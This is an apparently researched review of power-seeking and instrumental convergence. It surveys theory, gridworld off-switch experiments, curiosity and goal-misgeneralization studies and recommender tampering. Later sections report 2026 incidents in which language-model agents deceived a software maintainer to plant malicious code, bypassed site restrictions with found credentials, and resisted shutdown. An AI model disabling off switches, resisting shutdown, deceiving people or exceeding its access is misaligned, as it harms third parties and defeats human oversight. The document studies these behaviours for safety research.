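Permuted inclusion gives the weakest guarantee because an option's additional lottery may help only agents that would have chosen that option without it. Suppose Y offers a single lottery over outcomes A, B and C, with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). X offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns Y's lottery into the first of X's, and X has a second. But an agent that prefers A to B should choose Y, and one that prefers B to A should choose X, so each choice is equally likely.

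Gallow warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney grants that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary but thinks they still matter, because an agent may give something up or take a risk to get something useful. If X beats Y by interiority, every random agent would accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach X.

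Tarsney also uses the definitions to explain why particular means are convergent. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, with roughly the same results as if it no longer existed, or it can do something else. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as before. Money or computing power may improve an agent's chances whatever it wants, though he admits that this is a considerable idealisation. He acknowledges that few real choices meet the tests for inclusion or interiority, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

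### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that even a more flexible measure, one that ranks every pair of positions, cannot predict the choices of random agents in general. Under any such ranking, a random agent is sometimes more likely to choose the lower-ranked position.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two doors. Behind the left door, the agent can remove any one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. Behind the right door, it can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The agent's expected utility depends on its goal:

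| Utilities of the four outcomes | Remove the worst | Boost the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent should go left if it is content with all but one outcome, and right if it wants only one outcome. More generally, if the utilities from highest to lowest are a, b, c and d, the left door is better exactly when b + c is greater than a + d.

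All the members of an orbit favour the same door, because the agent can remove or boost whichever outcome it chooses, however the utilities are reshuffled. Nearly all agents go left if most are easy to please, and right if most are hard to please. Both populations fit Tarsney's definition of a random agent, so no single ranking of the doors, including a tie, gives the right prediction for both.

A numerical measure doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent can give that set. Both doors score 31/48, even though we might be almost certain which one an agent will choose. Turner and colleagues' POWER can rank any two states, but only after someone specifies how likely each goal is.

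We already know what many narrow optimizers are for, so we can predict which option each should choose. Counting reshuffled goals would not reveal this. For a program that controls a freezer, almost any temperature below a limit is acceptable, so the program benefits most from being able to prevent one bad outcome. A program that searches for a rare molecule benefits most from being able to make one good outcome more likely.

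### Near-absolute power

The problem of ranking disappears when power is absolute. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, including the one it values most, so no position can be better for it. Tarsney adds that almost absolute power is almost as attractive, which is why he finds the convergence thesis more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining such power.

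Many narrow optimizers already score nearly as high as they can, so they have little reason to risk a failed attempt to gain power.

A narrow system is very unlikely to gain near-absolute power over the world, but it may easily have such power over the few outcomes that its goal distinguishes. If a lift controller's goal depends only on which floor the lift is on, and the machinery works, the controller can bring about every outcome that matters to its goal by moving the lift to any floor it serves. A strong chess engine can almost always determine whether it wins, draws or loses against a beginner.

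This kind of power is usually harmless, but it can conflict with people's control over the lift. Suppose a maintenance crew sometimes switches the lift to manual control, and the controller has a single command that locks the crew out. Using the command would bring the controller closer to complete power over the lift's position. If it plans ahead and its score includes no penalty for locking people out, it has an incentive to use the command under most goals about where the lift should be, even if none of its goals concern anything else.

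### Where the analyses conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney about whether power is convergent comes from how they describe outcomes. Tarsney says that an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had ceased to exist. In Gallow's grand worlds, sitting idle and ceasing to exist are different outcomes, and the agent may value them differently. No lottery is then available from both positions, so neither inclusion nor interiority can apply.

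Tarsney and Gallow differ about self-improvement for a similar reason. Tarsney counts it as a way of getting more out of the available information, which an agent can always ignore. Gallow treats it as a step the agent may dislike because it cannot easily foresee the consequences.

Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions because the real world contains all these differences. That is reasonable for an agent that might care about anything, but it fits narrow optimizers badly because their scores ignore most differences between outcomes. Suppose a delivery planner's score depends only on when parcels arrive. If it has a spare van, it can leave the van parked and get the same score as it would without the van, or use it and perhaps do better. Tarsney's simplest definition therefore applies to the planner almost perfectly. This supports the claim that narrow systems have incentives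 to gain resources, but only resources that the planner can use and can gain without lowering its score.

Thorstad's objection to reshuffling also applies to these more general results. Gallow and Tarsney both work with random goals and say that real agents' goals may not resemble them. Thorstad cites Gallow to support the view that deriving dangerous power-seeking requires substantive assumptions about the agent. Tarsney's proof about rankings also supports this view, although he defends part of the convergence thesis.

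Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney draw different practical lessons from this uncertainty. Gallow stresses that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Thorstad holds that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an equally strong argument. Tarsney replies, in effect, that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. With a narrow system, a better option than arguing about the odds is often to read its scoring rule, list its actions and check whether any of them would gain it something the rule rewards.

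## Experiments with small trained agents

Researchers can identify a system's incentives from its scoring rule and list of actions, but they need experiments to find out whether training leads the system to act on them. Small reinforcement-learning agents are convenient for this because researchers can change the task or the algorithm and retrain from scratch. These agents have no general intelligence. Most are small neural networks that receive a grid or a picture and choose a move. Some have nevertheless learned to disable an off switch, stay alive or hoard supplies.

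Such behaviour can have three explanations. Suppose a polishing machine steers around its power plate. It may have predicted that the plate would stop it from reaching its goal. It may be repeating routes that earned reward in training, without predicting anything. Or it may have learned in another building to avoid dark tiles, and the plate happens to be dark.

The theorems describe an agent that does whatever is best in its present environment, and only a machine that plans fits that description. A habit can coincide with the best policy in the training environment, so the theorems may correctly describe the machine's behaviour there, but they give no reason to expect the habit to change when the environment does. An experimenter can test whether a machine is planning or following a habit by changing the environment after training. If the owner visibly disconnects the plate, a machine that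 plans will drive across it whenever that is quicker, while a machine with a habit will keep steering around it.

### An off switch on the shortest route

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a tiny warehouse in which an agent loses a point at every step and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable this interruption by detouring over a button. The designers wanted an agent that would neither seek nor avoid interruption, and so would ignore the button.

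In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that escapes interruption scores 42 on the 8-step direct route and 38 on the 12-step detour. An interrupted agent scores −100. The direct route averages −29, so the detour is much better. The detour would have the higher average score at any risk of interruption above about 3%.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow its moves, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, did not.

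The difference comes from how Rainbow handles the interruption. It estimates the value of each move on the assumption that it will make the best available move afterwards. When the agent tried to leave the freezing cell by moving left, the interruption replaced that move with a move up, so it stayed where it was. A small change to the program made Rainbow record the move that happened instead of the one it had proposed, so the failures never lowered its estimate for moving left. Ignoring discounting, it valued the direct route at 42 and the detour at 38, as it would if nobody ever interrupted it.

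Leike and colleagues linked the result to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy), as A2C does, or can learn about a different one (off-policy), as Rainbow can. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not predict the behaviour. They trained four algorithms on the off-switch task for 100 million steps, with 15 runs each, and recorded whether the trained agent first moved towards the button. They also used a second task, in which drinking a bottle of whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent's later moves partly random.

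| Algorithm | Next move it uses when valuing the present one | Heads for the button | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (off-policy) | The best one available | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (on-policy) | The one its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (on-policy) | The one that actually happened | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies (on-policy) | None, since it compares only total rewards | Yes | No |

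The results for Virtual Sarsa were less stable than they appear in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies. But Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode their moves, provided they keep trying every move in every state.

This is good evidence that the environment does not by itself determine what a narrow optimizer will do. All four algorithms were trained in the same warehouse with the same reward, and two of them ignored an incentive that was easy to act on. Those two were still competent, since they learned a policy that was optimal for a slightly different world. The same insensitivity led them to drink the whisky, so an operator who relies on it to protect an off switch may also get a system that fails to protect itself from damage.

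None of the algorithms in these experiments chose moves by searching through possible futures, and the researchers tested the agents in the same warehouse where they had trained them. A habit reinforced by reward is therefore enough to explain why some of the agents pressed the button. Each agent also had a single reward function chosen by its designers, so we can learn from the results whether a learner acts on an incentive, but not how many goals would create one.

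### Newer versions of the off-switch task

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 isolate the environment or the algorithm in small agents of this kind. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, keeps the old gridworlds but replaces the small networks with language models. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has the closest recent experiment. It extends the warehouse to two freezing cells, each with its own button and a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. The agent earns 32 points for reaching the goal and can refuse one of the two shutdown signals as part of an ordinary move, without penalty.

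The experiment compares five versions of a standard actor-critic agent, in which one part of the network chooses moves and another estimates future reward. Each version had 64 training runs. These are the results when only the signal that agents could normally refuse was active:

| Version | Accepted shutdown | Pressed that signal's button |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8% | 0% |
| Extra 2 points for accepting shutdown | 8% | 0% |
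| Extra 128 points for accepting shutdown | 9% | 0% |
| Unable to refuse the signal | 2% | 80% |
| Transformed goal | 92% | 0% |

The standard agent didn't need the button because it could refuse to shut down without penalty. Once it lost that option, the same algorithm usually learned to take the detour to the button and disable the off switch. Removing an action changes the environment in the theorems' sense, and here that change led the agent to sabotage the off switch instead of simply refusing.

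The third row is harder to reconcile with an optimal agent. Accepting shutdown earned four times the reward of reaching the goal, yet the agents rarely accepted it. All five versions began with 512 practice episodes in which every move refused shutdown, and the later training was apparently too short to overcome this. The standard agent's refusals may therefore also be due in large part to those practice episodes.

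A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The agent earns a point for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggers a signal. If the agent accepts the signal, its policy is replaced with one that avoids all unripe fruit. A practice phase reinforced accepting and refusing equally. Where fruit was plentiful, the standard agent still learned to refuse about 95% of the time. This is much better evidence that an incentive in the task can produce resistance to being changed, although refusing took only one action and the agent had many chances to learn the consequences.

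The transformed goal leaves the action available but removes the incentive to take it. For each move, the agent immediately receives an estimate of what the move would eventually have earned if the agent had refused, plus a bonus for accepting. The agent then loses no reward by accepting, and a detour to the button lowers its reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a related 2026 experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose agents could press buttons that made the game longer. The researchers rewarded the agents in a way that discouraged any preference for one length over another. They measured this neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its games over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the longer game scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for neutrality and did their task almost as well as possible.

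Both methods show that a suitable reward can make a small agent indifferent to shutdown in an environment where other rewards lead it to resist. The theorems allow for such goals, and these results show that a designer can find one without drawing goals at random.

### Curiosity and staying alive

Unlike the off-switch task, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gave agents no score to protect. It trained them in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for surprise. A second network tried to predict what the agent would see after each move, and the agent's reward increased with the prediction error.

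They also removed the end-of-game signal that a learner normally receives, because it can reveal the intended behaviour. For example, an agent that gets a point for every step until the game ends will try to survive. Without the signal, death is treated like any other event, and the game starts again afterwards.

The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death returns an agent to the start of the game, which it has seen so often that it can predict most of what happens there. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a long rally leaves an irregular pattern of bricks that is hard to predict, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall.

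The main measure was the game's own score, which the agents never received in training. With the better of two screen encodings, curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random. However, scores are only indirect evidence about survival, and game designers usually reward players for getting further.

Survival was clearly instrumental here, since the agents received no direct reward for it but gained more surprise by staying alive. But the result does not confirm the shutdown theorems. Death in these games returns the agent to the start, whereas the theorems treat shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. If the opening screen had been the least predictable part of a game, the same agents would have had a reason to die. The reward also changes as the second network learns, while the theorems assume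 a fixed reward for each state.

Another of the study's environments, a three-dimensional maze with a television that the agent could control, supports this reading. The agent could use the television to surprise itself without getting any further through the maze. This is close to Thorstad's Dreamland, since an agent that will explore a whole game to find new pictures may stop exploring when a screen supplies them.

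### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tests what agents learned by changing their environment after training. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places.

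The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. This gives modest support to Krakovna's reply to Turner, that goals differing in nearly every other way may still give an agent reason to stay alive. It is modest because the new levels had the same kind of dangers that had killed the agents in training, so the experiment did not test whether they would avoid an unfamiliar way of being shut down.

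A further test casts doubt on planning as the explanation. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The tendency to run right came from training, and it conflicted even with the critic's estimates.

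The experiments also bear on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had been equally likely to follow either feature. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent reward.

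Small changes to the training levels made a large difference, even with the same algorithm. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and those agents could then find it anywhere in a level. This supports Thorstad's expectation that broader training reduces such errors, at least when the training varies the right feature. Here that feature was the coin's position, since the original levels already varied enormously in everything else.

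### Hoarding keys

The keys-and-chests task comes closer to resource acquisition. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth having, and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It still opened chests along the way, so it was still performing its task. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it held.

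The agent's collection of surplus keys does not confirm instrumental convergence, although it looks like accumulating resources for their own sake. An optimal agent would not collect surplus keys, because doing so delays the remaining chests and lowers the discounted reward. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent has a reason to take resources only if they improve the result elsewhere, and a spare key in these mazes improves nothing. The theorems would predict that an agent collects keys in the training mazes but takes no more than it needs in the test mazes.

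More likely, the agent learned to seek keys for a real instrumental reason. Keys were useful in training, came before every reward, and were easier to connect with the agent's moves than the chests were. Training therefore reinforced a general attraction to keys, which persisted where that reason no longer held. The penalty for delay was also weak, since at the experiment's discount rate of 0.999, opening a chest 100 steps late reduces its value by only about a tenth.

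*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a newer version of the task that makes the ambiguity explicit. An agent that values keys for themselves behaves much like one that values only chests in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. An operator who saw only the first kind of level could not tell which agent training had produced.

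For a narrow optimizer, this result is more worrying than a confirmed theorem would have been. A system with a learned attraction to resources may keep gathering them after it has enough, whereas a system that gathers them because it has calculated their value will stop. Someone who reads the reward function of the first system will not find the problem there.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to define when such a failure counts as pursuing a goal. Their test compares how well two models explain an agent's path, one in which the agent heads for some square and one in which it reacts in fixed ways to its immediate surroundings. They applied the test to artificial paths on a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led reliably to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and one that wandered at random away from a memorised route had a probability of about 7%. The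 test can distinguish purposeful movement from confusion, but not planning from a sufficiently complete set of memorised moves, because a table listing the right move for every square would produce the same paths as a planner.

### Maps of POWER

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of power, for each position in a 31-cell maze, using rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, where it can reach several cells in one move. A far-sighted agent has the most near the centre of the maze, but the differences between positions are small because it can retrace its steps.

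Harris and Suo then added a second agent. The first, which stands for a human, works out its best policy for each goal before the second starts to learn. That policy then stays fixed while the second agent, which stands for an AI, finds the best response to it. The two have unrelated goals. For every combination of positions, Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER and then measured the correlation between the two sets of values:

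| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four figures are negative, so positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. Forbidding the agents to share a cell reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lose options by standing next to each other, but increases it between far-sighted ones. Under this rule, a far-sighted AI agent's POWER is highest where it can trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

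The agents in the left-hand column conflict even though they can pass through each other, because the model makes each agent's reward depend on both agents' positions. When the AI agent moves, it changes the human agent's reward, which would not happen if that reward depended only on the human agent's own position. The human agent also cannot adapt, because its policy is fixed before the AI agent begins to learn. The trapping result is more convincing because the agents in it can block each other.

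*The Veto Variable* cites the software from this project as evidence that researchers have measured power-seeking in gridworlds. Maps of POWER can show where an environment creates an incentive, but they describe an optimal agent and so assume the competence that the other experiments test.

Learning agents can also come into conflict. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent deep Q-learning agents in a game called Gathering, where each apple is worth a point, and varied the supply of apples. In the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses, two hits from a player's beam remove a rival for 25 steps. This leaves more apples for the player that fired, but firing takes time. Leibo and colleagues found that conflict could emerge from competition over the apples, and that agents became more aggressive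 when apples were scarce. The researchers did not have to give the agents opposed goals or any concept of a rival. As with the off switch, however, the agents trained in the setting where they fought, so reinforcement could have taught them to fire without any planning.

### An experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments directly tests the theorems' central claim about how many reward functions favour shutdown. Researchers could test it by training thousands of small agents in the polishing machine's building, each with a different random reward function, and recording how many learn to shut themselves down. If training finds the best policy for each agent, the proportion should stay within Turner and Tadepalli's limit, which is 1% for a building with 99 rooms where a far-sighted agent can stay.

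Experimenters could then keep the building fixed and vary how long the agents train or how they explore. If the rooms are hard to reach, agents with little training should shut down much more often than the theorem allows. Moving the trained agents to a second building, with the power plate in a new place and a different colour, would show whether the agents that had avoided the plate were planning, repeating a route or avoiding a colour.

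## Evidence from deployed systems and live tests

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or products each user sees. They are narrow optimizers in the ordinary sense, because they can only select and rank items, and they are usually scored on clicks or viewing time. Unlike gridworld agents, they operate in an environment that includes people's tastes, since what a recommender shows people today may change what they click on next month.

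### Recommenders that change their users

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose own predictions or behaviour change the data they later receive. One of their examples is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its users, as its designers intend, or by changing the users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it were not there, and warn that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it.

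For example, suppose a program shows a user one item a day. The user clicks on 60% of ordinary news items and 50% of angry commentaries. After five days of nothing but commentary, the user's taste changes for good, and from then on the user clicks on 90% of commentaries and 20% of news items. A program that cares only about today's click shows news. A program that also counts later clicks, with discount rate γ, should change the user's taste if

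0.5 + 0.4γ⁵ > 0.6

which is true when γ is above about 0.76.

The company could also reveal the incentive without making any program more far-sighted. Suppose it runs many short-sighted programs side by side for 30 days and then copies the one with the most clicks per user. A program that shows only news would average 18 clicks per user. A program that shows only commentary, perhaps because it started with a mistaken estimate, would average 25, so the company would copy that one. The company would then be selecting for changing people's tastes, even though each program optimizes only for the next click.

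Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a standard Q-learning recommender on simulated users, and it learned to make recommendations that shifted their preferences. In the warehouse, a blind spot made Q-learning ignore the off switch. That blind spot does not protect users here, because nobody overrides the recommender's choices. The result supports the claim about narrow optimizers, since Q-learning learned to shift preferences without needing any concept of a person or a preference. But the experimenters designed the users so that their preferences could shift, so the experiment shows that a simple learner can find this incentive where it exists and provides little evidence about how easily real people's tastes change.

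Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before a recommender's release, how it would shift users' preferences. Their method uses data, not hand-written rules, to model how preferences change. It then compares users' predicted preferences with a standard for "safe" shifts, such as their initial preferences or those they would have after random recommendations. In simulation, recommenders penalized for unwanted shifts stayed significantly closer to the safe standard. The method's estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as the simulator's true values.

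These three results come from simulations, although Carroll and colleagues hope that others can apply their method to real users' data. A company could run a live test by randomly assigning users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted recommender and comparing their behaviour months later. This would show whether the recommender had changed what people click on, but not directly whether it had changed their preferences, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, there is no ground truth for human preferences. A person may click on angry commentary more often without liking it any better.

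### Whether influence over users is power

In the news example, changing the user's taste raises the program's expected clicks from 0.6 to 0.9 a day but lowers a far-sighted program's POWER, the theorems' measure of power. The program has more long-run options before the change, because it can still change the taste later but can't reverse the change once it is made.

Other kinds of influence fit the theorems better. If a user comes to click on almost anything the recommender suggests, it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, which would help with most goals about what the user reads. If the user deletes the app, the recommender can no longer affect that user, much as if someone had shut it down. A recommender that optimizes for later clicks therefore has an incentive to keep people from leaving. A measured shift in preferences does not show which of these changes a recommender has caused,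 so it is not enough to tell whether the recommender has gained power.

The recommender studies bear more directly on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about regions an agent is indifferent to. If a score counts clicks but not whether people are glad their tastes changed, a far-sighted recommender has an incentive to sacrifice their satisfaction for clicks, just as the heating controller let the storeroom freeze.

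### The same test with different models

Language-model agents are a useful contrast to recommenders because they are broadly competent, able to write code, use many software tools and communicate with people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several such agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. After earlier attempts at the task failed, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer. The attempt was unsuccessful, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

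According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets outside the test. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions. On these counts, the other six models acted outside the test in one of their 79 runs. Internet access alone therefore did not determine what the agents did. The comparison is rough, however, because the exercise used both an existing simulated network and a newly built one.

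Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made a better comparison for AISI. They gave eight models the same 100 scenario descriptions, each with a cybersecurity task and a clearly stated target. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and another program imitated the outside world. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who was not part of the task, and what its written reasoning gave as the main reason when it did not:

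| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
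| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. All the models faced the same scenarios, so differences between the models must explain most of this variation.

The last column helps distinguish restraint due to limited competence from restraint for other reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. It might try if the attack were easier, and a more skilled model with similar motives might try the same task. Opus 5.5's restraint seems less likely to depend on such obstacles, if its written reasoning is reliable.

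The fall in Anthropic's figures has another possible explanation. The newer Claude models were much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of alignment (whether they act as people intend). This possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated.

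Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet connection was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic's separate replays from one point in the transcript produced the attack 83% of the time with Mythos 5 and 0–13% with three other models.

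The replays are also relevant to the moral refusal Thorstad obtained from GPT-4o. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked directly, most of the models they tested answered that the attack would harm a real person. Yet six of the seven frequently attacked in the same circumstances when they resumed the task. A model's moral answers are therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a long and difficult task.

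### Taking away the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic published a review of unintended actions by its models on real websites, during evaluations and in internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the cases involved persistence, where a model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish its task. For example, models reached data behind a paywall or submitted real forms that they should not have. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

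An impossible task may encourage an agent to try workarounds because a failed attempt leaves it no worse off than not trying, unless its goal penalizes breaking the restriction. The scheduling program should keep requesting memory for the same reason. In one case, a model found working access credentials in a website's settings file and used them to query the site's server directly. A narrow program would rarely find such workarounds.

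Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but it changes only the models' environment, so fewer incidents in these evaluations would not be evidence that the models have become less inclined to work around restrictions.

Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. If it later restores internet access and finds fewer incidents, it will have to work out whether the new training or the new monitoring caused the drop. To find out, it could test models from before and after the training change in the same simulated setting, with the same monitoring.

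### Why the incidents are hard to interpret

Nobody can yet read a language model's goals the way an experimenter can read the reward function in a gridworld. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it complete the assigned task. They concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect because they lack details of the model's training. Anthropic similarly described earlier incidents as showing a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

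On that account, the models broke into systems as a means to an end, which fits instrumental convergence. However, training that rewarded workarounds could have produced a habit that persists whether or not a workaround helps, like the small agents' attraction to surplus keys. The transcript of a single incident would look much the same under either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers could give a model an easy, permitted route to its target and see whether it still breaks the rules.

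Several causes were also present at once. In AISI's July test, the agents had a hard task, live internet access and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributed its own earlier incidents to both a failure of operational security and problems with the models. Investigating a single incident cannot show how much each condition contributed. For that, we would need experiments that change one condition at a time.

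Published incidents are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate because that search deliberately included many transcripts from ordinary tasks and training environments. A useful rate would count only occasions when a model could have gained something by breaking into a system.

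OpenAI has cautioned that its reports of individual cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" and admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed. Cases in which a model holds back are even easier to miss. Mint also describes an unreleased Anthropic model that stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was a real organisation. The public knows about that decision because the attack had already begun. If the model had never started, Anthropic would have had no incident to report.

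### How much the record supports

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines what he calls the Empirical Argument. It starts from evidence that some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. The first conclusion drawn from this is that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown too, and the next is that some will do so even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects little disagreement before the last step, which he thinks needs far more evidence.

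Thorstad focuses on the study he considers the most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

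Thorstad points out that resisting shutdown did no significant harm in this study, that the study used only one task, and that the stubborn resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. He also cites work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Telling them why they were being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. The models may therefore have resisted mainly because they had an unfinished task and unclear instructions. If so, the study is weak evidence that they valued staying switched on.

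A defender's best reply is that AISI's results answer some of these objections. They cover 100 scenarios and eight models from two companies, and six of the eight sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. In the replays, explicitly telling a model not to attack sometimes failed to stop it. A defender can add that nobody could safely observe an agent about to cause a catastrophe, so the evidence has to come from smaller harms. AISI's results make it more credible that capable agents will sometimes use harmful means to complete an assigned task. But attacking a third party differs from resisting shutdown, and all of AISI's scenarios concerned cybersecurity. Thorstad still seems right that the last step of the Empirical Argument lacks support.

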